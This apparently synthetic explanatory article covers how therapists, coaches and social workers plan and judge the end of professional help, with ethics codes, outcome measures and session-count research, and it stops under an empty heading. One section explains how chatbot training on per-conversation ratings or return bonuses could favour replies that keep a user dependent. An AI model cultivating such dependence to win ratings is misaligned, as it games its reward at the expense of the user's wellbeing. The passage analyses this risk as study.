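# Planned endings in therapy, coaching and social work as a model for AI assistants

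## What is a planned ending in therapy, coaching and social work?

A planned ending is the agreed close of a course of professional help. The helper and client use their last meetings to prepare for it, and afterwards the client manages alone or with support from elsewhere. Professionals call any ending of their work with a client *termination*, including unplanned endings, such as when a client stops turning up.

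Some writers use "termination" more narrowly. *Termination and Abandonment* (Barnett and Coffman, 2015) quotes a definition of it as the "ethically and clinically appropriate process by which a professional relationship is ended". By that definition, a therapist's ceasing to answer messages counts as abandonment rather than termination. The wider sense is more useful for comparing endings because it doesn't assume that they were handled well.

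People now bring the same kinds of problems to chatbots, sometimes for months or years, with no planned last conversation. Whether a developer could train a chatbot to work towards a user's independence depends partly on how training works and partly on what human helpers do when they plan an ending.

### The parts of a treatment episode

A treatment episode is a course of help with a beginning and an end. Suppose a client, Ruth, has not driven on a motorway since a collision two years ago and now turns down work because of it. At intake, her therapist listens to her story, explains the method and the fees, and tells her that treatment will probably end after about eighteen sessions, or sooner if she is ready. Barnett (2016), in *6 Strategies for Ethical Termination of Psychotherapy*, treats discussing the ending at the start as part of informed consent. A client whose therapist is a trainee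 with five weeks left is agreeing to something quite different from open-ended treatment, and she has a right to know which she is being offered.

Next come the goals. "Feel less anxious" would leave the two of them arguing in month five about whether Ruth had got there. So she picks something both could check: driving to work by the motorway, alone, every working day for three weeks. An agreed, observable sign of this kind is a graduation goal. Barnett's reasoning is that nobody can know when treatment should end without first agreeing what it is for, though the goals may well change on the way. (Helpers also use questionnaires and their own judgement to decide that a client is ready.)

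Most of the sessions belong to the working phase. Ruth practises, at first one junction at a time, and every few weeks she and the therapist review how far she still is from her goal. In the ending phase, they go back over what has changed, plan for bad days and say goodbye. They may also space the meetings further and further apart, which is called tapering. Bhatia (2017), in *Ending Therapy*, reports a study of 233 licensed US therapists who used about 17 percent of sessions for this phase. For Ruth that would be three sessions out of eighteen. Each therapist was describing a case that had a termination phase, so the figure leaves out clients who just stopped coming.

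After the last session, the therapist may make a follow-up call, or offer a booster session if the fear returns. If another problem has emerged, such as debt, the therapist arranges a handover to someone who deals with it. Barnett and Coffman add that termination "is not absolute" and that clients should know they may get in touch again.

Coaching is structured in much the same way. The International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional association with its own credentials and ethics code, defines a coaching engagement as running from initial assessment and goal setting, through regular sessions and progress tracking, to an evaluation of outcomes. The written agreement typically sets the goals and the duration. The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) similarly says in *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients* that American social workers should tell clients, before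 work starts, what the service is for, what limits a payer puts on it and what period their consent covers.

### Five types of ending

Ruth's ending, if all goes to plan, will be mutual. Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025), in *Termination of psychotherapy*, a systematic review of 67 empirical articles on individual therapy with adults, distinguish five types:

- **Mutual:** therapist and client agree to stop.
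- **Unilateral:** one side stops, typically the client, with little or no warning.
- **Forced:** outside circumstances compel the therapist to stop, as when a clinic closes.
- **Transfer:** the therapist leaves and passes the client to a colleague.
- **Premature:** the client leaves before the intended time, or without ever having fully engaged.

The types overlap. If Ruth stopped replying after session four, her ending would be both unilateral and premature. If her therapist's placement ended and a colleague took over her care, it would be both forced and a transfer.

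ABPP's *Time to Say Goodbye*, a guide from the American Board of Professional Psychology, says that the most common ending is the completed one, in which both parties are satisfied that they have met the goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues collected less encouraging figures. In one university setting, 31 percent of endings were mutual, 34.5 percent were premature, and 34.5 percent were due to external factors such as graduation. In a second study, therapist and client had negotiated only 27 percent of endings. In a third, 93 percent of social work students had experienced a forced ending, which is unsurprising because students leave when their placements end.

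This evidence doesn't give a fair estimate for therapy in general, because the calendar forces endings at universities and training clinics, and the reviewers deliberately excluded the separate literature on premature termination from their search. But it does give reason to doubt that most endings are planned and agreed.

In the same university research, premature endings became less common as therapy went on. Mutual endings were rare at first, became more common until about session eight, levelled off until about session 28 and then rose again. Clients and therapists may also describe the same ending differently. In one comparison, 44 percent of clients but only about 26 percent of therapists said therapy stopped because goals had been achieved. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, mutual endings are associated with greater satisfaction and better results. However, the way therapy ends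 may not be the cause, since it is easier to agree on stopping with a client who has already improved.

### Two duties in the codes of ethics

Professional codes give the helper two conflicting duties: to stop when the client no longer benefits, and not to abandon a client who still needs help.

Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's Ethics Code covers when and how psychologists in the United States end therapy. The code's 2017 edition kept the standard's earlier wording. It requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. A draft revision from December 2024 keeps these three grounds. Before therapy ends, psychologists must offer "pretermination counseling" and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the actions of the client or an insurer make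 this impossible. They may stop at once if a client threatens them.

Barnett and Coffman think many therapists misread these obligations and keep treating clients for fear of a complaint. They point out that therapists have no duty to treat anyone indefinitely and do not need the client's permission to end treatment. Since *Capps v. Valk*, a 1962 Kansas case, American courts have asked professionals to give notice and a real opportunity to find someone else. A professional who ends treatment without giving these may be liable for the consequences.

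Under the NASW code, social workers should end services and relationships that are "no longer required or no longer serve the clients' needs or interests". They should also "take reasonable steps to avoid abandoning clients who are still in need". They may withdraw abruptly only in unusual circumstances, and they should help arrange any services that need to continue. They must not end a service in order to start a social, financial or sexual relationship with the client. They may stop over an unpaid bill only if the payment terms were clear, the client is in no imminent danger, and they have discussed the consequences of non-payment with the client.

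The coaches' code, whose current version took effect on April 1, 2025, is looser. Under Standard 1.2, coaches respect everyone's right to end the relationship at any point and for any reason, within the terms of the agreement. Under Standard 4.3, they "remain alert to indications that there might be a shift in the value received" and raise it with the client. ICF's commentary, *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), is firmer. It makes coaches responsible for disengaging once the value is no longer consistent, and for encouraging the client to consider other support. A coach may offer a closing session but must not press for one.

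Neither coaching standard mentions abandonment, and both use value as the test for ending, while the other two codes use need. This makes some sense, since a manager who hires a coach to get better at meetings does not have a clinical need. It also means that a satisfied client could continue almost indefinitely without anyone breaching either standard.

Practice lags behind the guidance in therapy as well. Olivera, Gómez Penedo and Roussos (2018), in *A Call for “Negotiation” in the Termination Process*, interviewed former clients and found that many had felt unable to mention stopping to their therapist, even after long treatments and real changes. Some therapists wait for the client to raise the subject because they think this respects the client's autonomy. Olivera and colleagues object that a compliant client may keep quiet for fear of hurting the therapist, and stay in a treatment that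 has stopped helping. They suspect that training is partly to blame, because they recall whole courses on how to begin a treatment but not one complete lesson on how to end it.

### Can help be finished?

In *Analysis Terminable and Interminable* (1937), Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, distinguished two meanings of "the end of an analysis". In the practical sense, an analysis ends when analyst and patient stop meeting, which should happen once the symptoms have gone and the analyst sees no need to fear their return. In the ambitious sense, it ends only when further analysis could not change the patient any more. Freud thought this second kind of ending was possible in a minority of cases, where the illness came mainly from a trauma, and he was wary even about those. One of his patients, a woman who had been unable to walk, recovered after nine months of analysis and stayed well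 through family disasters and financial losses. Twelve or fourteen years later she had an operation, fell ill again and never recovered.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on present thoughts and habits through practical exercises, has a more modest aim and less trouble with endings. Judith Beck's 1995 list of CBT principles, reproduced by Wills, includes the aim "to teach the client to be her own therapist". Rabinowitz and colleagues report that CBT therapists usually bring up the ending at the very start and warn clients that setbacks may follow it. When a patient relapsed, Freud asked whether the analysis had ever been complete, whereas a CBT therapist sees a relapse as something the client has practised for.

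The ideal behind the CBT view is called working oneself out of a job, which means that the helper succeeds when the client stops needing the helper. A clinician writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2014) compares the feeling to seeing a child off to college, and counts a therapy as successful when the patient has got what she came for and no longer needs, or even wants, a therapist. The clinician acknowledges that a psychoanalyst might complain that a therapist who says this aloud cuts short the patient's fantasies of being trapped, which the two of them could have learned from exploring.

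A therapist who charges by the session loses income when a client gets better and leaves. The loss is small if someone on a waiting list takes the hour, but a therapist with few clients has a financial reason to let therapy continue, so a written duty to stop matters most for that therapist. The ideal of a planned ending also doesn't fit everyone, since some people with severe mental illness need help on and off for a very long time. Whether long-term help makes clients dependent, and whether that harms them, are separate questions with their own evidence.

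### How developers train a chatbot, and what the reward leaves out

A chatbot, by contrast, gets its habits from training. Its developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then shapes how it replies. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. The chatbot then produces many replies, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also use rewards from programs that check whether code runs, models that grade replies against written principles, and users who press a thumbs-up button.

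A training target is a measured quantity that training either raises, as a reward, or keeps within a limit, as a constraint. The developer looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected reward E[*R*] while keeping an expected cost E[*C*] at or below a ceiling *d*. *R* might be the user's rating, and *C* the share of goodbyes that the chatbot answers by pleading with the user to stay. Both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what the developer cares about, and a proxy can fail to track it accurately.

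Suppose Ruth takes her fear to a long-horizon chatbot, one that the same person uses over weeks, months or years and that often remembers earlier conversations. Version A effectively calms her every morning before she sets off. Version B does the same for some weeks, then asks her to try the drive first and write to it afterwards. Say she rates both 4.5 out of 5 on average. A year later, she can drive without the chatbot if she used B, but if she used A, she stays at home when her phone is flat. Because the ratings collected during the conversations are identical, training on them would not favor B. The difference would show up only in the follow-up outcome, meaning how she is doing some time after the help has stopped, which no one measured.

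In practice, B would probably score lower than A. Ruth may be annoyed and mark it down on the mornings when it holds back, and training would then push towards A. If the developer adds up ratings over all conversations, the gap is much larger. At 4.5 points each, 300 conversations with A come to 1,350 points and 60 with B come to 270, because a user who has finished adds nothing more to the total. A bonus for coming back the next day would also favour A.

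A chatbot trained like this may still encourage independence. It may have picked up the habit from therapists' writing, the people comparing replies may happen to like it, or the developer's written principles may include it. But a grader who sees only the conversation can reward only a reply that looks like good preparation. Whether Ruth can later get to work on the motorway by herself affects training only if somebody checks.

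## How do helpers decide that a client can manage without them?

Human helpers can't know in advance how a client will do after the last session either. A therapist and client decide when to end based on what they can observe during treatment: whether the client has reached the agreed goals, how she scores on a symptom questionnaire, and how many sessions she has had. Each of these is a proxy, and a client can do well on one and badly on another.

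### Agreed goals

Scoring Ruth's goal of driving to work on the motorway every day for three weeks as a plain yes or no would hide a good deal of progress. Goal Attainment Scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman published in 1968 for outpatient mental health services, gives credit for partial success. Before the work begins, the helper and client describe five possible results for each goal. According to *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, the expected result scores 0, a better one +1, a much better one +2, a worse one −1 and a much worse one −2. Staff at the Australian brain injury service in *Rehabilitation outcomes at discharge from staged community-based brain injury rehabilitation* agree three to five goals with each client at admission and score them at discharge.

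Ruth's scale might look like this, with her position at intake marked "start":

| Score | Driving (weight 3) | Work (weight 2) | Sleep (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Never uses the motorway (start) | Refuses every job that needs it (start) | Dreams of the crash five or more nights a week |
| −1 | Drives it alone on some working days | Accepts some of these jobs | Two to four nights a week (start) |
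| 0 | Drives it alone every working day for three weeks | Accepts any such job within an hour's drive | One night a week |
| +1 | Also drives one unfamiliar motorway | Accepts jobs up to two hours away | One night a month |
| +2 | Drives any motorway, day or night | Looks for jobs further away | No such dreams for two months |

Ruth starts at −2 for driving and work but at −1 for sleep. This follows the rule in *Goal Attainment in an Individually Tailored and Home-Based Intervention*, a study of people with long-standing brain injuries, which set the starting level at −2 if the person could not get any worse and at −1 otherwise. Ruth already never uses the motorway, so that cannot get worse, but her dreams could become more frequent. The drawback of starting at −1 is that no level lies between the start and the expected result, so going from four bad nights to two does not raise her score.

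The weights are optional. In *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement*, the team weighted each goal from 1 to 3, according to how much it mattered to the person and how hard the team expected it to be. The helper then combines the scores *x* and weights *w* into a single T-score, for which *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* gives the standard formula:

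T = 50 + 10 × Σ*wx* / √(0.7 × Σ*w*² + 0.3 × (Σ*w*)²)

Say Ruth finishes with +1 for driving, 0 for work and −1 for sleep. The weighted sum is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 2. The denominator is √(0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 36) = √20.6 ≈ 4.54. Her T-score is 50 + (10 × 2)/4.54 ≈ 54.4, up from 25.8 at intake.

The 0.3 is the correlation that Kiresuk and Sherman assumed between a client's scores on any two goals. Dividing by the root puts clients with two goals and clients with five on the same scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, as long as helpers set the goals without bias. If Ruth's therapist had been cautious and made every level one step easier to reach, the same results for driving, jobs and dreams would have given her a score of 67.6. That difference would matter a great deal to anyone who used the scores to pay therapists or train chatbots. Critics of the method also object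 that scoring is subjective and that the levels are not equally far apart. Ruth's first solo drive may have been far harder for her than all the later ones, but the formula gives every step on a goal the same value.

With equal weights, Ruth's T-score would be 50, which means "as expected", even though she still has the dreams. A service can use such a figure to compare groups of clients, but Ruth and her therapist would do better to decide whether to stop by going through the scale goal by goal and asking whether the dreams justify more sessions.

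### Symptom scores

Each client has different goals, so a service cannot use goals to compare how unwell Ruth is with how unwell another client is. It can use a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, on which clients rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27.

Someone whose depression hasn't changed may still score 14 one week and 12 the next. In 1991 Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed a test of whether a change is larger than this kind of noise, the *reliable change index*:

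RCI = (last score − first score) / S_diff, where S_diff = SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

SD is the standard deviation of scores in a comparable group, and *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if it had no measurement error. If the index is above 1.96 or below -1.96, measurement error alone would produce a change that large less than 5 percent of the time. For example, with an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.88, S_diff is 2.94 and a client's score has to change by more than 5.8 points. *Attentional Bias Modification in Virtual Reality* used a longer questionnaire on social anxiety and calculated an S_diff of 7.7, so its participants' scores had to change by more than 15 points.

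A client can make a reliable change and still be very unwell. Jacobson and Truax therefore also asked whether the client's last score belongs with those of people who don't have the problem. They called this *clinically significant change*, and there are three ways to draw the line. The virtual reality team put it at the edge of the clinical group's range. *A workplace Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) intervention for improving healthcare staff* put it at the edge of the healthy group's range. *A waitlist-controlled trial of group cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety*, which involved people with Parkinson's disease, put it midway between the two groups' averages. When the two groups' scores overlap, the edge of the clinical range is the hardest line to cross and the edge of the healthy range is the easiest, so the same client may count as recovered in one study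 and not in another.

The two tests together sort clients into four categories. *Validity of clinically significant change classifications yielded by Jacobson-Truax and Hageman-Arrindell methods* defines recovered clients as those who have changed reliably and crossed the line, and improved clients as those who have changed reliably without crossing it. The rest are unchanged or have reliably deteriorated. The categories have some support, since clinically significant change is associated with clients' satisfaction and with clients' and therapists' own ratings of change. But researchers don't all use the labels the same way. In the Parkinson's trial, "improved" participants had instead crossed the line without changing reliably.

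NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression, uses fixed thresholds. The *NHS talking therapies manual* (NHS England, 2018, updated March 2024) counts a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, as a clinical case and a change of 6 or more as reliable. On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, the thresholds are 8 and 4. A patient has recovered if at least one score was in the clinical range at the start and both are below it at the end. A patient has reliably improved if at least one score shows a reliable fall and neither shows a reliable rise. A patient who meets both definitions has reliably recovered.

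Take Daniel, whose PHQ-9 score falls from 17 to 8 while his GAD-7 score goes from 6 to 5. He started as a clinical case for depression and no longer is one. His fall of 9 points is above the threshold of 6, and his anxiety score was never in the clinical range and has barely moved. He has reliably recovered. Other PHQ-9 scores, with the same anxiety scores, would have led to different results:

| First and last PHQ-9 score | Fall | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
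|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 8 (Daniel) | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 to 8 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 22 to 13 | 9 | No | Yes | No |
| 17 to 13 | 4 | No | No | No |

Recoveries without reliable improvement, like the one in the second row, are fairly rare. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) gives a recovery rate of 50.7 percent and a reliable recovery rate of 48.1 percent among patients who started as clinical cases. About 5 percent of that month's recoveries (1,279 of 24,704) came without reliable improvement.

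The manual advises against ending Daniel's therapy as soon as he scores 8. It lists discharging patients the moment they reach the recovery threshold among practices that can make a service's figures look better without helping patients. It says the service should first make sure that the patient has learned enough to stay well and has a plan for preventing relapse. It also asks clinicians to look at the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how much the problem interferes with work, home and social life. If Daniel's symptoms are low but he still can't face his job, more sessions may be right.

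Low scores can also mislead when a client avoids what she fears. If Ruth's therapist recorded a specific phobia, the programme would measure her progress with the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, neither of which covers driving. She might score below both thresholds at intake because she keeps away from motorways, even though she would be at the very bottom of the scale for her own goals. The manual describes this problem in social anxiety, where people who avoid feared situations can be badly disabled and still have a low GAD-7 score. It also warns that a trauma patient may report fewer intrusive memories because she is avoiding more reminders.

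Therapy also may not be the cause of a fall in symptoms. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and extreme scores drift back towards a person's usual level. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* raises this problem about clinical cut-offs. One review estimated that 53 percent of people with major depression in waiting-list and cohort studies recover within a year. The cause matters less for deciding when to stop than for judging the therapy, since Daniel may be just as ready to leave if he would have recovered anyway. He and his therapist need to know whether his score of 8 is his new usual level or only reflects a good week.

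### The number of sessions

In 1986, Kenneth Howard and colleagues asked how much therapy people need, treating one session like one unit of a drug. They pooled outpatient data and estimated how many sessions it took for half the patients to reach a set standard of improvement (Payne, Stringer and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*). About 50 percent had measurably improved by session 8 and about 75 percent by session 26 (De Geest and Meganck, 2019, *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*).

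In this *dose-effect model*, every session helps, but each helps less than the one before. Lutz, Martinovich and Howard later wrote a patient's expected score after *S* sessions as *Y*(*S*) = *a* + *b* × log(*S*). Because of the logarithm, going from 4 sessions to 8 brings as much improvement as going from 8 to 16. A curve of the kind Howard fitted, drawn through the two figures above, shows about 86 percent of patients improved by session 52. The second 26 sessions would help only another 11 in every hundred patients improve.

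Michael Barkham and colleagues proposed a rival account in 1996, the *good-enough-level model*. In this model, people improve at different speeds and leave when they feel well enough, so their progress determines the number of sessions. For example, three clients might each want to lower a symptom score by 10 points. One improves by 2 points a session and leaves after 5 sessions, one by 1 point and leaves after 10, and one by half a point and leaves after 20. The average gain per session among those still in therapy is 1.17 points at first, 0.75 after session 5 and 0.5 after session 10. The curve flattens because the faster clients leave, even though nobody's progress has slowed. A manager who capped therapy at 10 sessions because later ones seemed to do little would cut off the slowest client halfway to her goal, when each session was still helping her as much as the first.

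The model came from a randomised trial that compared 8 sessions with 16. Clients assigned fewer sessions improved faster, but they had not chosen how many sessions to have, so early departures by fast improvers can't be the whole explanation. The deadline itself may have sped up their improvement. De Geest and Meganck's review of 28 studies gives this idea some support, since time limits seem to put pressure on both clients and therapists, raise expectations and make therapists more directive. In one early comparison, time-limited counselling did better on clients' ratings and psychological tests, while the counsellors preferred to work without a limit.

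Limits also have drawbacks. More than two thirds of 18 American therapists working under insurers' limits said that being unable to control the length of therapy got in the way of its success, and many felt that therapy ended before the client was ready. They also reported that clients often believed they would be cured within the number of sessions authorised, a number the insurer had chosen for its budget. Australian psychologists with limits of one to seven sessions said that without limits they would go deeper and focus less on symptoms. These are therapists' opinions, and therapists have both clinical and financial reasons to dislike limits.

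Later researchers have challenged Howard's figures. Hansen, Lambert and Forman objected that his data did not come from ordinary practice, where they found that only 20 percent of patients improved, after an average of five sessions. They estimated that it takes well over 20 sessions for more than half of patients to make a clinically significant gain. Feaster, Newman and Rice argued that most studies of this kind confuse whether different people need different amounts of therapy with whether similar people do better with more of it. A therapist would need to answer the second question to estimate what another ten sessions might do for Daniel. Payne and colleagues add that routine records have no comparison group and so can't show the effect of a given number of sessions. The clinical researchers they surveyed said they lacked the evidence to choose a number.

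Treatment guidelines often recommend a number of sessions. Carey, Huddy and Griffiths (2019), in *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, quote English guidance that recommends 16 to 20 sessions of individual CBT for depression. They point out that a trial in which 16 sessions beat no treatment shows that 16 can work, but not whether 6 would have been enough. They also worry that such numbers encourage clinicians to focus on keeping clients in treatment.

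The largest recent study of timing, *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2026), followed 7,161 depressed adults with starting PHQ-9 scores of at least 10 through up to 48 sessions of online therapy within a year. Of these, 67.9 percent responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half, and 45.6 percent reached remission, a score below 5. Those who responded did so at a median of session 6, and those who reached remission did so at a median of session 8.

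Of the patients who responded, 81.9 percent first did so by session 12 and 96 percent by session 24. Those are about 56 and 65 percent of all patients. The 65 percent is lower than Howard's 75 percent by session 26, but the two studies defined improvement differently and many patients in the newer one left early.

Outcomes after the first response are more useful for deciding when to stop. At least four sessions later, 81 percent of responders were still in care and 53 percent had maintained their response. At their last recorded session, 66 percent were in response. A therapist who ended treatment at the first good score would have discharged many people just before they slipped back. This is good evidence for waiting to see whether an improvement holds.

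Forand and colleagues also looked at patients who were still in therapy after 24 sessions without having responded. The researchers could predict who would respond later from whether patients' scores had already fallen somewhat and how much they varied from week to week, but not from anything known at intake. They suggest reconsidering the plan at 24 sessions, and switching treatment for someone whose scores have stayed high and flat. Most of them work for the company that provided the therapy, and they had no untreated group for comparison. But their advice gives therapists a reason to review progress at a set time without ending therapy then.

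### How the decision happens in practice

Very little research shows whether therapists use any of these measures to decide when to stop. Rabinowitz and colleagues found a long theoretical debate about criteria for ending, but hardly any evidence on which criteria therapists apply. They cite two studies. The advice in one is to listen for cues that the client is ready. In the other, Marit Råbu and colleagues found that clients and therapists reached the decision through discussion, without predetermined criteria. The pairs often took a break or tapered their sessions while deciding, and they talked about possibly starting again. Both clients and therapists said that feelings had driven them, not all of which they had discussed with each other.

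An agreed end date doesn't settle the question either. In a study by Anne Fortune, 41 percent of cases ran past the planned end because the goals were incomplete, or the client was ambivalent or had got worse again. The decision to extend or stop usually depended on the goals and, to a lesser extent, on the therapist's caseload. The 41 percent figure is consistent with therapists sensibly adjusting their plans to the client, but also with some clients getting worse as the date approaches and their therapists giving way.

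Clients usually raise the subject of ending. In several of the studies in the review, they had initiated 59 to 67 percent of endings. In a study by David Roe, 56 percent of therapists opposed the ending. Roe also asked about timing and found that about 40 percent of treatments had ended on time, 37 percent too early and 23 percent too late. Satisfaction was lower in both the early and the late group, so continuing therapy to be safe can also leave people less satisfied with it.

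### Do clients and therapists agree that the goals were met?

Rabinowitz and colleagues contradict themselves about whether clients or therapists are more likely to cite achieved goals as the reason for ending therapy. They report that 44 percent of clients and 25.8 percent of therapists in one study gave this reason, but a few paragraphs later they write that therapists cite goal achievement more strongly than clients do.

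Those percentages come from *Comparing Therapist and Client Perspectives on Reasons for Psychotherapy Termination*, by Hunsley, Aubry and colleagues (1999). They took therapists' reasons for ending from 194 files at a psychology training clinic, then telephoned 87 of the former clients to ask for theirs. Three quarters of the clients whose therapists had recorded success agreed that it was an important reason, but only half of the therapists whose clients reported success had recorded it. If both fractions describe the same group of agreeing pairs, clients cited success about one and a half times as often as therapists did.

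The size of the gap is less certain. An article from the Society for Psychotherapy gives the clients' figure as 38.6 percent instead of 44. *Reasons for Terminating Psychotherapy* (Westmacott, 2011) reports counts from the same study, 75 percent of 32 clients and 16 of 33, which imply 24 agreeing pairs in one direction and 16 in the other. These two numbers of pairs can't both be right if "success" means the same thing each time.

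Another study does fit the review's opposite claim, so neither therapists nor clients are reliably more optimistic. In 2003 Todd, Deane and Bragdon compared the forms that therapists and clients filled in at a training clinic, and found that therapists were more likely to give improvement as the reason for ending. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

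Therapists seem to have most trouble recognising failure. No therapist in Hunsley's study recorded dissatisfaction as a client's reason for leaving. Yet ten clients said a very important reason was that therapy was making things worse, and thirteen said the same of feeling that it was going nowhere. Therapists had recorded four of those thirteen as having achieved many or all of their goals. As Westmacott points out, the therapists were students writing reports that their supervisors would read, so some may have known more than they wrote.

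Westmacott's own study avoided this problem by having a researcher question clients and therapists separately after therapy ended. Of 107 pairs at a training clinic, 52 agreed that the decision had been mutual and 31 that the client had made it alone. The other 24 pairs, or 22.4 percent, disagreed about who had made the decision. In mutual endings, clients and therapists largely agreed on how important each reason for ending was. That comparison left out the 24 pairs who disagreed about how therapy had ended, so it may overstate how often clients and therapists see an ending the same way.

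When clients had decided alone to end therapy, their therapists underestimated how much the feeling that therapy was going nowhere had influenced the decision. The therapists also missed signs of improvement. These clients' average distress had fallen from 17.2 to 10.3 on a 40-point questionnaire, while their therapists' ratings of how well they were functioning hardly changed, from 66.6 to 66.8 out of 100. The two scales measure somewhat different things, so therapists' misjudgment may not explain the whole gap. But a therapist who sees no change will probably regard the client as a dropout, even though the client may have left because she felt well enough.

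Such misreadings happen partly because clients keep things to themselves. Regan and Hill asked 24 clients at a training clinic to write down what they had thought or felt but not said in a session, and asked the therapists to guess. Most of what the clients had held back was negative, and the therapists guessed 17 percent of it. A questionnaire before every session gives clients another way to report that they are no better, or that they are well enough to stop. It also leaves the therapist with a recent score if someone doesn't come back. NHS England says its services now have outcome data for 98.5 percent of patients who have a course of treatment, because they measure at every session. Earlier services, which measured only at the start and the end, tended to overestimate their success because the people with missing final scores had usually done worse.

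## How do therapists prepare clients for the end, and do the gains last?

Once Ruth and her therapist have set a last date, they have perhaps three sessions left. Therapists from very different schools would spend those sessions much the same way. John Norcross and colleagues asked 65 experts about each of 80 things a therapist might do at the end of a successful individual therapy. The experts came from six schools: psychoanalytic, humanistic, cognitive behavioural, interpersonal, multicultural and integrative. *Expert Pantheoretical Advice for Psychotherapy Termination* (Greenberg, Norcross and Zimmerman, 2017) sorts the practices the experts endorsed into eight groups.

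### Eight tasks for the last sessions

With Ruth, the eight might go like this:

1. Prepare explicitly for the ending. The therapist reminds her when the last session is, asks what she thinks it will be like, and goes over what has gone well. The duties in the ethics codes belong here too.
2. Talk about feelings on both sides. "Is there anything about our meetings you'll miss? Anything that annoyed you?"
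3. Discuss how she will cope in future. They work out what could bring the fear back, such as a near miss or a winter without driving, and which of her new skills she would use. The therapist adds that she can return if she needs to.
4. Help her use the skills outside therapy. Ruth plans to drive one unfamiliar stretch of motorway a month, and the therapist tells her she will get better at handling new problems as she goes.
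5. Treat her development as unfinished. "You'll have bad days on the road. Most drivers do." The therapist also mentions where she could get help with things they never got round to.
6. Look ahead to further growth. Having faced the motorway step by step, Ruth may find that the same approach works for the job interviews she has been putting off. The therapist might also suggest a few weeks' break before the last session, so that she can see what life without therapy is like.
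7. Review what she has gained. They put her first scores next to her latest ones, and the therapist asks her why she thinks they changed. Then they say goodbye.
8. Express pride in her progress and in the work together. "You did the driving. I've enjoyed working with you, and I'm a bit sad to stop."

These results come from the experts' own answers about successful cases. They are good evidence that therapists agree, but not that any of the eight tasks helps a client. They also don't apply to everyone who starts therapy, since Greenberg and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of patients leave early without getting better.

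According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, the experts also agreed that therapists should not dwell on how rare complete success is or use travel metaphors. Greenberg and colleagues, however, use such a metaphor at the end of their article, where they hope that trainees will learn to talk with patients about "the journey they have taken together".

Trainees get little practice at any of this because their clients drop out more often and their training placements end. Greenberg and colleagues suggested that a checklist might help, and at least one now exists. *The Termination Checklist* is a one-page form with the eight tasks and a column headed "Completed/Plan?". It leaves out the trial break, which is a pity, because the other items on the experts' list are all conversations, and only the break lets a therapist see how the client manages alone.

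The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *How We Say Goodbye*, a 2008 overview by Hardy and Woodhouse, reports that clients mostly describe pride, calm, independence and a sense of accomplishment when therapy ends. Therapists have traditionally expected conversations about the ending to be painful, but in one study 69 percent of clients appreciated the chance to discuss their reactions with the therapist. Most of this research concerns short treatments, though. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that many clients feel a sense of loss, including those leaving long psychoanalytic treatments, and that clients feel more hurt and angry when the therapist ends the treatment. People who have lost someone before tend to care more about discussing the ending.

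### How CBT builds the ending in from the start

Cognitive behavioural therapists bring up the ending and possible setbacks in the first session, so clients are less likely to take a bad week in month four as proof that nothing has worked. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, therapists also ask clients how long they expect to need therapy, and then mention the ending regularly so that it doesn't come as a surprise.

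Homework makes up much of the treatment. Ruth's therapist can't sit beside her every morning, so Ruth drives one junction on Tuesday, writes down what she feared and what happened, and brings her notes on Thursday. Online CBT relies on homework even more. *The relationship between posttherapeutic Cognitive Behavior Therapy skills usage and follow‐up outcomes* (Eilert, Wogan and colleagues, 2022) studied a programme in which clients worked through modules with worksheets and mood records, while a supporter sent written feedback every 7 to 10 days. Either way, clients learn the skills in the places where they will later need them, mostly without the helper there.

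The therapist also helps the client take credit for her progress. Suppose Ruth arrives delighted at having driven the whole route and says, "I just kept hearing your voice." The therapist might ask what she did when the lorry pulled in front of her, and have her describe how she slowed down, kept breathing and carried on. Only thanking her would leave her thinking that she needs the voice. If she believes that she did it herself, she has a reason to expect that she can do it again after the sessions stop.

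Near the end, the therapist and client write a relapse-prevention plan, which should be specific enough to use on a bad day. Ruth's first warning sign might be taking the old road instead of the motorway "because of the roadworks". She would respond by driving one junction of the motorway that same day and the whole route within the week. If she was still avoiding it after two weeks, she would phone the therapist. The plan gives her a known remedy for a lapse, though this is harder to believe in when she has pulled over, anxious, than in a calm session.

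Sessions then move further apart. Rabinowitz and colleagues give a typical sequence of every two weeks, then monthly, quarterly and twice a year. Tapering doesn't have to add sessions. Eighteen weekly sessions would take Ruth 17 weeks. If she instead has fourteen weekly sessions, two more at two-week intervals, one a month later and the last one three months after that, the same eighteen sessions span about 34 weeks. This gives the therapist longer to see whether her improvement holds while she does most of the work herself.

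The last part is the booster session. Ruth and her therapist might meet six months later to review the plan, practise any skills that have weakened and deal with any new problems.

### How long the ending takes

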